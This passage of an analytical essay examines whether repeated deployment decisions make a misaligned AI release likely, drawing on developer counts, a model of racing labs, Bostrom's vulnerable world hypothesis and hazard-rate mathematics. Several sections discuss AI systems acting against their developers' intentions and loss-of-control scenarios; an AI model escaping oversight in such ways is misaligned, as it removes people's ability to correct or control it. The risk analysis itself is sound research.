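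So dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at the few companies that spend the most, and then spread. Pilz and colleagues agree with Yudkowsky about this, but not about whether the leaders' continuing advantage can protect anyone. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models for defence, for instance by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this would work in every field, since biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. Yudkowsky doesn't think a system weak enough to be safe could provide enough protection, because stopping every other developer takes a great deal of power.

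Leaders' advantage can also shrink. Some tasks have a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending improves them little. If the ability to cause a catastrophe has such a ceiling, leaders gain little once they reach it, while followers continue to catch up. Even without a ceiling, society has only the time between a leader's discovery and its spread to prepare. At current lags for open-weight models, that would be four to about seven months.

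### How many developers are there now?

Building the strongest models remains extremely expensive. The book's online supplement gives about $30,000 as the price of an H100, one of the most common AI chips as of mid-2025, so the 100,000 chips of a leading training run would cost about $3 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. Few firms can manufacture the chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain. They estimate that hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills to improve the algorithms, but allow that the number could be much higher.

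The small number of companies setting capability records also suggests that few developers will be able to deploy dangerous AI. On Epoch's scores, about nine releases set a new high in the year after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Four companies made all of them: OpenAI made five, Google DeepMind two, and xAI and Anthropic one each. Some of these records mean little, since Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points and the scores are uncertain by several points.

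However, a model may be dangerous without having the highest score. By late April 2026, at least seven developers had a model within ten points of the highest score, including Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI had advanced by roughly ten points since the previous August. Ten is therefore a reasonable estimate for the number of developers less than a year behind, but too high for the number at the very front.

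*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass thresholds that governments use in regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Kumar and Manning first project the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They then estimate the share used to train released models and divide it among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts, with the range they consider 90% likely for 2028, are as follows.

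| Training computation above | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | Range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 23 | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 0 | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10^27 operations | 0 | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

These are counts of models, and one company can release several. The database behind the forecast includes only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. Kumar and Manning found that every observed count from 2020 to 2023 fell within their method's ranges, but this is a weak check because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

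The number of models near the frontier grows much less. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with no clear upward trend to 2028. If only the most capable systems in the world are dangerous, the number of deployment decisions stays roughly constant. If a system becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, as Yudkowsky assumes, the number rises every year, and the table undercounts it because the computation needed to reach that level keeps falling. Kimi K2.5, for instance, is below even the lowest threshold in the table.

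### From developers to decisions

Each way of counting gives a number of decisions per year to replace the 20 assumed in the earlier example. The right-hand column keeps the illustrative 1% chance per decision and treats decisions as independent, although a shared cause could make the total much lower.

| What counts as a decision | Decisions per year | At least one deployment in ten years |
|---|---|---|
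| A release that sets a record on Epoch's index | 9 | 60% |
| A release within a factor of ten of the largest training run | 15 | 78% |
| Ten developers deciding twice a year | 20 | 87% |
| A new model above 10^26 operations, at the pace forecast for 2028 | 34 | 97% |

The choice of definition alone moves the result from 60% to 97%. Uncertainty about the chance per decision has a larger effect, since that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The counts also leave out most internal use. Companies use models for their own research before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. On the other hand, releases should count only once models are capable of serious harm, so some or all of the 2026 releases may not belong in the total.

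### Do more developers make each one less careful?

The argument so far assumes that an extra developer only adds more deployment decisions. An extra developer could also make every other developer's decisions riskier, because a company with more rivals has more reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this effect.

In this model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. The model covers the AI Futures Project's takeoff period, from AI that automates coding to AI that outdoes the best human experts. Reaching the end of that period sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab that gets there a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrive together. A catastrophe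 at any lab destroys what all three would have gained. Delay reduces the danger because safety knowledge accumulates over time.

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. With N labs, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly rate at which labs discount later rewards, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value at the end of the period. N multiplies r because each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard that its speed adds. The other term is the value of taking the prize from rivals. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, a lab requires each month of delay to reduce the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, the three labs would require only 0.25 points, because they would count the whole hazard and one of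 them would win the prize in any case.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
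| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule is close to a halt on capability research. Takeoff still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes that the labs' total computing power doubles every six months. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk under the common rule would fall further, to 4.1%. Racing labs would respond to the same requirement by raising their research share to 75%, and their risk would fall only to 54%.

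Adding labs increases risk mainly by making each lab race harder. The hazard reduction that a lab demands is 5 points a month with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. With four labs, each already puts everything except the fixed safety share into capability research, so a fifth lab makes no further difference. These results assume that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each additional lab instead brings its own hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

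If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

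The 18 months and 75% for racing are inputs that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's worked example, choosing κ so that three labs would race at exactly that pace. The model's findings are the comparisons of racing with the common rule, with other numbers of labs and with one lab's restraint, and they depend on further assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate at all, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If the starting chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed pace.

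In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, because each lab's research would advance all of them together. The labs would then voluntarily choose the slow pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this, because labs release findings with a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The last of these matters most for Yudkowsky's argument. Publication would remove the labs' reason to race in Gan's model, which has a fixed set of labs, but outside the model it would also make it easier for new developers to join.

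## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis add?

Rivalry can make each developer hastier, but the deployment argument also needs a reason why the chance of deployment should never shrink to nothing. Bostrom offers one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people haven't been especially careful about what they invent.

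Bostrom illustrates the danger with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the alternative history, a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea, and he could not have persuaded them to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed students would have guessed why. Scientists abroad would also have made the discovery themselves, and once the method was public, somebody would have used it.

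### What does the hypothesis claim?

The simple version of the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's more precise version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

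The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for three features of the present world:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
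- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation isn't doomed, because the claim is conditional on civilisation staying in the default condition. People could leave that condition, or somebody could invent adequate protection against a vulnerability.

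### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom calls the glass-and-battery bomb "easy nukes" and uses it to represent technologies that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction (Type 1). Such a technology could ruin civilisation even if no single bomber could, because if anyone could destroy a city, hundreds of people probably would, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to qualify as Type 1. If a bomb of a few kilotons took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, one success would be enough, and Bostrom expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

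In "safe first strike" (Type 2a), a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something enormously destructive. During the Cold War, many people believed that neither superpower could destroy the other's missile submarines in a surprise attack. Bostrom notes that they may have been wrong, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that for a time the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. If both sides had found submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have escaped largely unharmed, and each side would have been afraid to wait. In "worse global warming" (Type 2b), many actors each do a little of the damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees. People could cause this without wanting to, because they would still benefit from driving and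 burning coal.

The last kind (Type 0) is devastation by accident. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom thinks the real chance of this is negligible, but the calculations behind such estimates can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes wouldn't contribute.

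### Where does misaligned AI fit?

AI companies that deploy a system they fear because a rival might go first fit Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. He makes the connection in a note about a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The harm can be accidental. He imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning that a nuclear test had a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would take ten more years. They might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

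Developers who sincerely believe that a misaligned system is safe look more like the physicists in Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario. Bostrom distinguishes such cases from coordination failures by asking whether the actors would still go ahead if they could coordinate perfectly. If they would, the disaster comes from bad judgment or bad luck, and an agreement among them wouldn't prevent it. Most real cases probably involve both problems, since a developer in a race has less time to find its mistakes and more incentive to believe a reassuring test result.

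The other two kinds fit less well at present. Many small deployments that each give AI systems slightly more influence could add up, as in "worse global warming". "Easy nukes" would become the better comparison if ordinary people gained the means to build dangerous AI. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. At the same rate, the chance that any of ten developers had such motives would be about one in 100,000. So while there are few developers, ordinary commercial and strategic incentives matter far more than malice.

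### New discoveries and repeated decisions

In Bostrom's urn, each draw is a discovery, and nobody knows a ball's colour until it is out. In the argument about AI, the repeated event is a decision about whether to use a ball that people already suspect is black. The two fit together, because continued research eventually produces a dangerous technology and many actors then decide what to do with it. Bostrom covers those decisions in a note, which makes the familiar point that with enough independent actors, somebody will almost certainly act.

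If people drew without replacement from an urn of 100 balls, one of them black, the chance of having drawn the black one would be 50% after fifty draws and 100% after a hundred. For independent decisions that each carried a 1% risk, the chances would be only 39% and 63%. If the urn held no black ball, every draw would be safe, just as a thousand deployments would be harmless if alignment were easy for everyone. Bostrom doesn't estimate how many balls there are, so his hypothesis doesn't predict when a black ball would be drawn. Both arguments fail if the draws or decisions stop, or if something makes the technology safe.

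Bostrom's three conditions explain where a chance like 1% per decision might come from, and why more conscientious managers might not reduce it to almost nothing. A developer that takes a risk keeps the profit or prestige, while everyone shares the danger, so Bostrom doubts that appeals for voluntary caution would achieve much. The lack of global governance explains why developers don't all hold back together, and why an agreement that restrains them this year may lapse later.

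Bostrom gives an example in which making people more altruistic might achieve little. Suppose nearly everyone could take an action that saved them a small share of their annual income, but civilisation would collapse if half the world did so. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that it took a saving of 2% to tempt them, they would avert disaster only in cases where the saving was between 1% and 2%. An AI company that forgoes a major release may give up much more than 2% of its annual income.

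The conditions don't establish how likely each decision is to lead to the deployment of misaligned AI, or that such AI would devastate civilisation. The hypothesis defines a black ball as a technology that makes devastation extremely likely by default, so calling AI a black ball assumes much of what an argument for catastrophe needs to prove. If people could usually detect and shut down a misaligned system in time, AI would be a grey ball.

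*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies similar reasoning to highly advanced future AI systems. It defines a "state of vulnerability" as one in which such a system has, or could obtain, enough ability, access and permissions to cause a loss of control once some catalyst occurs. According to the playbook, economic and strategic pressures make it implausible that society will avoid this state. Developers could refuse to deploy any system that seemed about to cause a loss of control, but this would be hard or impossible to judge in advance. The remaining option is to restrain each advanced system with safeguards and oversight for as long as it operates. Only a small minority of the playbook's pathways stay safe throughout, although a count of pathways doesn't show how likely each one is.

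### Exits and their price

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One is to stop developing technology, but this would require invention to stop almost everywhere, and he would regard permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He prefers selective restraint, which slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones. For instance, he advises against research on using lasers to separate uranium isotopes, which could make bomb material easier to produce. Even a month's delay might matter if it gave people time to put defences in place.

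Another way is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from "easy nukes" by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether destroying civilisation would take one member of this group or many thousands, and he treats each factor of ten in that range as about equally likely. A halving covers only about a third of one factor of ten, so it would rarely decide the outcome. Changing motives is more promising for "safe first strike", where making a few governments less hostile towards each other might be enough.

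That leaves preventive policing and global governance, which address different dangers.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Needed to catch individuals before they act | Needed if any state refuses to police its own people |
| Safe first strike | Little help, and might make conflict between states worse | Needed to stop states from acting on their incentives |
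| Worse global warming | Usually unnecessary, because states can penalise polluters afterwards | Needed to bind states that would let others bear the cost |

If everyone misjudges the danger, as in the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a world authority may make the same mistake. It would need better risk assessment as well as the power to act.

Bostrom describes a scenario of extreme policing that he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck that continuously sends video and sound to AI programs, which pass anything suspicious to human officers. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world economic output. A small number of companies training AI in very large data centres would be much easier to watch than eight billion people. But if people could train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, enforcement would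 have to reach into homes.

These exits have their own dangers, which Bostrom acknowledges but mostly sets aside. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let a majority suppress unusual ways of living. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival system left as an example of a better way. A single authority over AI would leave fewer separate chances for a reckless deployment, but its errors would affect everyone.

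Bostrom also doesn't think it is safe to wait until a black ball appears. Governments can take decades to reach an agreement, a surveillance system would take years to build, and the warning might come only hours or days before the damage. States could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody might later switch the rest on. Designers could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use it, although he doesn't claim to know whether such safeguards would last.

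### Objections and replies

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Tabarrok treats Bostrom as recommending measures that he only analyses. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom, in his list of policy implications, says a general capacity to deal with black balls like easily made bioweapons would require worldwide real-time surveillance. Both have a point, because Bostrom does say that certain vulnerabilities would require surveillance, but he leaves open whether they exist and whether surveillance would be desirable overall.

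In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn model treats invention as essentially random. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly anticipates this when he suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours. A map would help most with technologies that nobody has yet thought to pursue. But companies continue to build more powerful AI systems even though many people already fear misaligned AI, and a warning on a map wouldn't remove the companies' incentives.

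Tabarrok also emphasises that one invention can protect against another. For example, vaccines and protective equipment could counter engineered diseases without surveillance of the population. He argues that if every dangerous technology has an antidote, faster invention across many fields may be safer than caution, because people will more often find the two together, or find one sooner after the other.

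Closing a vulnerability sooner could make a large difference. If a vulnerability carried a 1% risk of disaster each month, leaving it open for ten years would give a 70% chance of disaster, compared with 45% for five years. Drawing several balls at once would help less. In an urn of 100 balls with one black ball and one antidote, drawing ten at a time instead of one would raise the chance of getting the antidote before or together with the black ball from 50% to only about 55%.

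The same reader objected that discovering an antidote doesn't mean people are using it. Deploying a dangerous technology once, in one place, may be enough to cause the harm, so protection may have to work everywhere and continuously. Tabarrok answered that an antidote should count only if it is cheap and powerful enough to neutralise the danger when people discover both together. That definition meets the objection, but it makes the claim that every black ball has an antidote much harder to believe. For misaligned AI, the antidote would have to be something like a reliable alignment method that every developer adopts, including the least careful.

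Tabarrok doubts that governments would use their power well even if they knew which technologies to restrain. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are inefficient, he says, yet almost every country has them because they benefit a politically active minority. He also expects bans to work best on the least dangerous people. If governments prohibited laser enrichment of uranium, GE and Hitachi would obey, but North Korea and Iran might not. The reader replied that extra controls could be temporary and limited to particular activities, and needn't involve a permanent world state.

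Ćirković adds that repression could create more people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. More surveillance might radicalise more people, which would seem to justify more surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, but his main example is fictional, and he calls for further research. For AI, the effect would matter mostly after dangerous systems became available to individuals.

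Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the hypothesis on political grounds, seeing it as an uncritical embrace of the logic of security. Their main subject is Sears (2020), *Existential Security*, which proposes a security policy centred on the survival of humanity instead of the nation. They warn that a global security elite could pursue its own interests in humanity's name. They also report an earlier criticism by Cremer and Kemp that Bostrom blurs the difference between a threat, which is direct and looming, and a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a threat can end when it passes, but powers against risk might never end, because there will always be another possible risk.

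Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, who proposes more severe measures only as the danger grows. Ćirković's reply depends on someone judging the danger fairly. For AI, much of the evidence comes from the companies that want to deploy the systems, and the governments that would judge it may want the technology themselves.

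## When does a falling hazard rate stop the compounding?

If companies and governments got better at recognising dangerous AI, the hazard of a misaligned deployment would fall each year. Such a deployment could still be nearly certain in the long run, depending on how quickly the hazard falls and whether it approaches zero.

The chance that a misaligned deployment ever happens is still 1 − e^(−H), where H is now the cumulative hazard over all future time. This chance approaches 100% only if H grows without limit. If H levels off, there is some chance that developers never deploy misaligned AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states the same condition for existential catastrophes of every kind: survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite.

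### Three hazards that start at 5%

Suppose the hazard of a misaligned deployment, across all developers, is 5% a year today. If it stays there, the cumulative hazard H rises by 0.05 every year and reaches 2.5 after 50 years, which makes the chance of at least one misaligned deployment 92%. H grows without limit, so such a deployment is certain in the long run.

If the hazard halves every five years instead, the first five years add 0.18 to H, the next five add 0.09, the next five 0.045, and so on. The sum never exceeds 0.36, so the chance of ever deploying misaligned AI is about 30%, and nearly all of the risk comes in the first 25 years.

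A hazard can also fall towards zero and still add up without limit. Let it be 5% multiplied by 5/(5 + t), where t is the number of years from now. It is 2.5% after five years and 0.25% after 95. Adding it up gives

H = 0.25 × ln(1 + t/5)

The logarithm grows ever more slowly but without limit. The chance of deployment is 45% after 50 years and 73% after 1,000. It takes about 50,000 years to reach 90% and 500 million to reach 99%, so the eventual certainty of deployment has little practical importance.

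The last row of the table adds a hazard that falls quickly at first but never drops below 0.1% a year.

| Hazard, starting at 5% a year | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Halves every five years | 24% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Falls as 5/(5 + t) | 24% | 45% | 73% | 100% |
| Falls at a similar pace to a floor of 0.1% | 24% | 33% | 74% | 100% |

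After ten years, the three falling hazards have produced almost exactly the same risk. The difference between a 30% chance and certainty comes from what happens much later, so a good first decade is little evidence of which one is correct.

The third premise of the deployment argument, that the chance at each decision doesn't fall toward zero, is therefore stronger than the argument needs. The chance can fall toward zero if it does so slowly enough, and the dividing line is a decline in proportion to 1/t. Even when H is finite, it can be large enough to make deployment likely. If the third hazard fell as the square of 5/(5 + t), H would stop at 0.25 and the chance of deployment would be 22% over all time. If it fell as 5/(5 + t) raised to the power 1.1, H would stop at 2.5 and the chance would be 92%.

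The hazard also depends on how many decisions developers make. If the risk per decision halved every five years while the number of decisions doubled, the combined hazard would stay at 5%, and each developer's growing care would only offset the arrival of new developers.

### State and step hazard

So far the hazard has depended only on time. In AI it probably depends on what developers have built and what they are building. Gan separates the hazard accordingly into state hazard and step hazard, a distinction he credits to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard accrues each month that a system of a given capability is in use, because the system gets more opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard accrues with each advance in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger system. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless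 of how long that takes.

Suppose a lab has to pass through ten levels of capability. Each month at a level adds 0.01 to H (the state hazard), and each move to a new level adds 0.02 (the step hazard). At one level a month, the lab accumulates 0.1 from state hazard and 0.2 from step hazard, so the chance of disaster is 26%. At half the speed, it spends twice as long at every level, so the state hazard doubles to 0.2. If researchers learn nothing useful in the extra time, the step hazard stays at 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 33%.

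A permanent halt ends step hazard for good, so if all the danger lay in the steps, halting would make H finite. But the lab would still be running the system it had when it stopped, and if that system carried any constant state hazard, H would grow without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the second possibility by imagining a world that returned to its condition in 1924. Its hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

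The deployment argument includes hazards that come with each decision and hazards that accumulate over time, and a slower pace does not by itself help with either. If developers face a decision only when they have a new model, spacing the models further apart postpones the decisions without reducing the number needed to reach a given capability. If a developer has already built a dangerous system and is holding it back, every month brings another chance that somebody steals it or that the company decides to deploy it.

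Slowing down could help if haste made each step more dangerous. In slides for a conference talk on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) let the hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. When ζ is 1, speed has no direct effect on the total step hazard. When ζ is 2, halving the speed cuts the hazard rate to a quarter but doubles the time, so the total is half as large. With ζ at 2, the best pace for the ten levels is about 70% of the original speed, where state and step hazard each contribute 0.14. Going any slower adds more state hazard than it saves in step hazard. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, concludes in its abstract that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", because risky technology already exists. Their results concern technology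 as a whole and don't cover slowing AI alone while other research continues.

### Learning during a pause

Delay becomes much more valuable if researchers use it to make later systems safer. Gan's single-lab model quantifies the gain under stated assumptions. It covers the same takeoff period as his racing model, with capability F running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

As before, computing power doubles every six months, and a lab at full speed spends half its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety research. Capability rises slowly at first and then very fast, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

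Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which starts at zero and grows by about 0.086 a month when safety gets its usual 5% of computing power. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so moving all of it into safety research, 20 times the usual share, speeds up learning only 2.7 times.

Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard rate, λ:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

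Here h(F) is the state hazard of a system at capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and pace is how fast F is rising. Both h and k grow with capability. The last factor reduces both hazards in the same proportion, so every 0.69 added to S halves the total hazard.

A year of safety research at the usual share adds 1.03 to S and multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper, also uses 1.03. Gan inferred this figure, rather than measuring it, from the AI Futures Project's risk estimates of 75% at full speed and about 40% under regulation. He treated the regulation as a one-year pause at the start of takeoff and calculated how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the risk that much. At full speed, H is 1.386. Multiplying it by about 0.36 gives 0.493, and the year of waiting adds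 0.018, for a total of 0.511, or a 40% risk.

Waiting early in takeoff adds so little risk because the first system in the model is fairly safe. The full-speed hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start of takeoff to 1.2 a month at the end, which would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe within one month. Three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months. A pause late in takeoff is therefore a poor choice, because the lab would be waiting with a very dangerous system when little hazard remained for new knowledge to reduce. Gan finds that a month's delay at the start cuts H by 0.117, but the same delay after about month 16 increases H. This assumes the usual share of safety research and that the lab afterwards follows the path it would have followed without the delay.

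Gan then considers a lab that pauses capability development for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. By the end of that year its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the full-speed path of development with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. It spends the rest on safety and reaches every milestone a year later than it would have at full speed.

This policy produces the 8% risk mentioned earlier. Gan calculated that figure by cautiously assuming that safety research is only 69% as productive as his fitted value implies, the lowest productivity at which the policy stays within his monthly hazard limit. At the fitted value, the risk is 2%. Customers get nothing until takeoff ends at month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received. If a regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value,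 the lab could learn for seven and a half months and serve customers afterwards. Customers would then lose only 4.1% over five years, but the risk would again be 8%.

The case for learning first depends on early knowledge continuing to protect later systems. If safety research became three times as productive by the end of takeoff, but half of what researchers learned at the start were useless by then, the best time to begin a one-year pause would move from the start of takeoff to about month nine. Waiting until then would reduce the risk only slightly, from 30% to 27%. If researchers learned nothing from safety research, slowing capability research to make takeoff last 30 months would raise the risk by about five percentage points.

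These totals count risk only until the end of takeoff. Gan assumes that the danger ends there, for example because a very capable system that is still under control could help to align its successors. This assumption makes H finite in his main scenario, and 8% is the total risk only if it holds. At the end of the learning-first policy the hazard is 0.049 a month, and half of it is state hazard, which wouldn't disappear when capability stopped rising. If capability stayed at its final level and the lab went back to spending 5% of its computing power on safety, extending Gan's numbers gives a state hazard that would fall by about 6% a month and add another 0.41 to H. The chance of catastrophe over all time would then be about 39%.

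The same extension gives a much worse result for the full-speed lab. Its state hazard at the end of takeoff is 0.6 a month. Continued learning would keep H finite, but H would still grow by about 7 after takeoff, so a lab that got through takeoff would almost certainly lose control later. Neither extension is Gan's, and both make the generous assumption that nobody builds anything more capable afterwards. If safety knowledge stopped growing, even the careful lab would face a constant hazard of 2.5% a month. Gan does consider danger that continues after takeoff, and finds that it makes late delays more worthwhile, because knowledge gained near the end lowers the risk throughout the period that follows.

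Gan also assumes that the lab follows whatever rule the regulator sets. In his other model, racing labs without a regulator put far less effort into delay.

### Does getting richer make the world safer?

Gan's danger lasts for months, and a regulator imposes the safety effort. Economists have asked whether a society would eventually choose enough safety for itself over centuries. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an early draft that he wrote at Columbia University, makes the hazard rate proportional to

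C^ε / Z^β

C is the world's consumption and Z is its output of safety goods, which range from pollution controls to the security of nuclear weapons. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. If society always devotes the same share of its resources to safety, C and Z both grow with the economy. The hazard then falls exponentially and H is finite if β is larger than ε, but if ε is larger, the hazard grows forever and catastrophe is certain.

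Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger, because technological risk seems to have grown over the past century even though people have begun to spend more on safety. In his main example, where ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, doubling both consumption and safety raises the hazard by about 7%. But as people in the model get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they move workers and scientists into safety. The hazard rises at first and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and a similar one appears in other consequences of growth, such as pollution. This can happen even if the people in the model don't care about distant generations.

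They do need a certain attitude to consumption, which economists describe with a number, γ. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. In their later paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out the long-run hazard in a model where technology steadily makes the world more dangerous and a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety.

- If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is certain.
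- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, like the third hazard in the earlier table, and catastrophe is still certain.
- If γ is above 1, the hazard falls exponentially, and civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

The finite total therefore depends on people valuing safety more as they grow richer, and on γ being above 1. Most of the empirical studies Aschenbrenner cites, on topics such as share prices and how much people work, support a γ above 1. But they measure how individuals treat their own money, and nobody has tested whether governments make decisions about civilisation the same way.

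The hazard rate can decline very slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with a γ of 1.5 and a hazard of 0.1% a year today, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rises for about 25 years and then starts to fall. Their formula implies that in the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. The chance of surviving forever is 65%, and the remaining 35% chance of catastrophe is spread over centuries.

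Faster growth helps in this world because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology and makes people willing to pay for safety sooner. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect reverses if safety measures improve on their own timetable. In another example, protective policies divide the hazard by the square of time, whatever technology does. H is finite if the danger from technology grows more slowly than linearly with time. If an acceleration makes it grow faster than linearly, H becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. AI could plausibly resemble this example, since developers can speed up capability research without speeding up lawmaking or alignment research.

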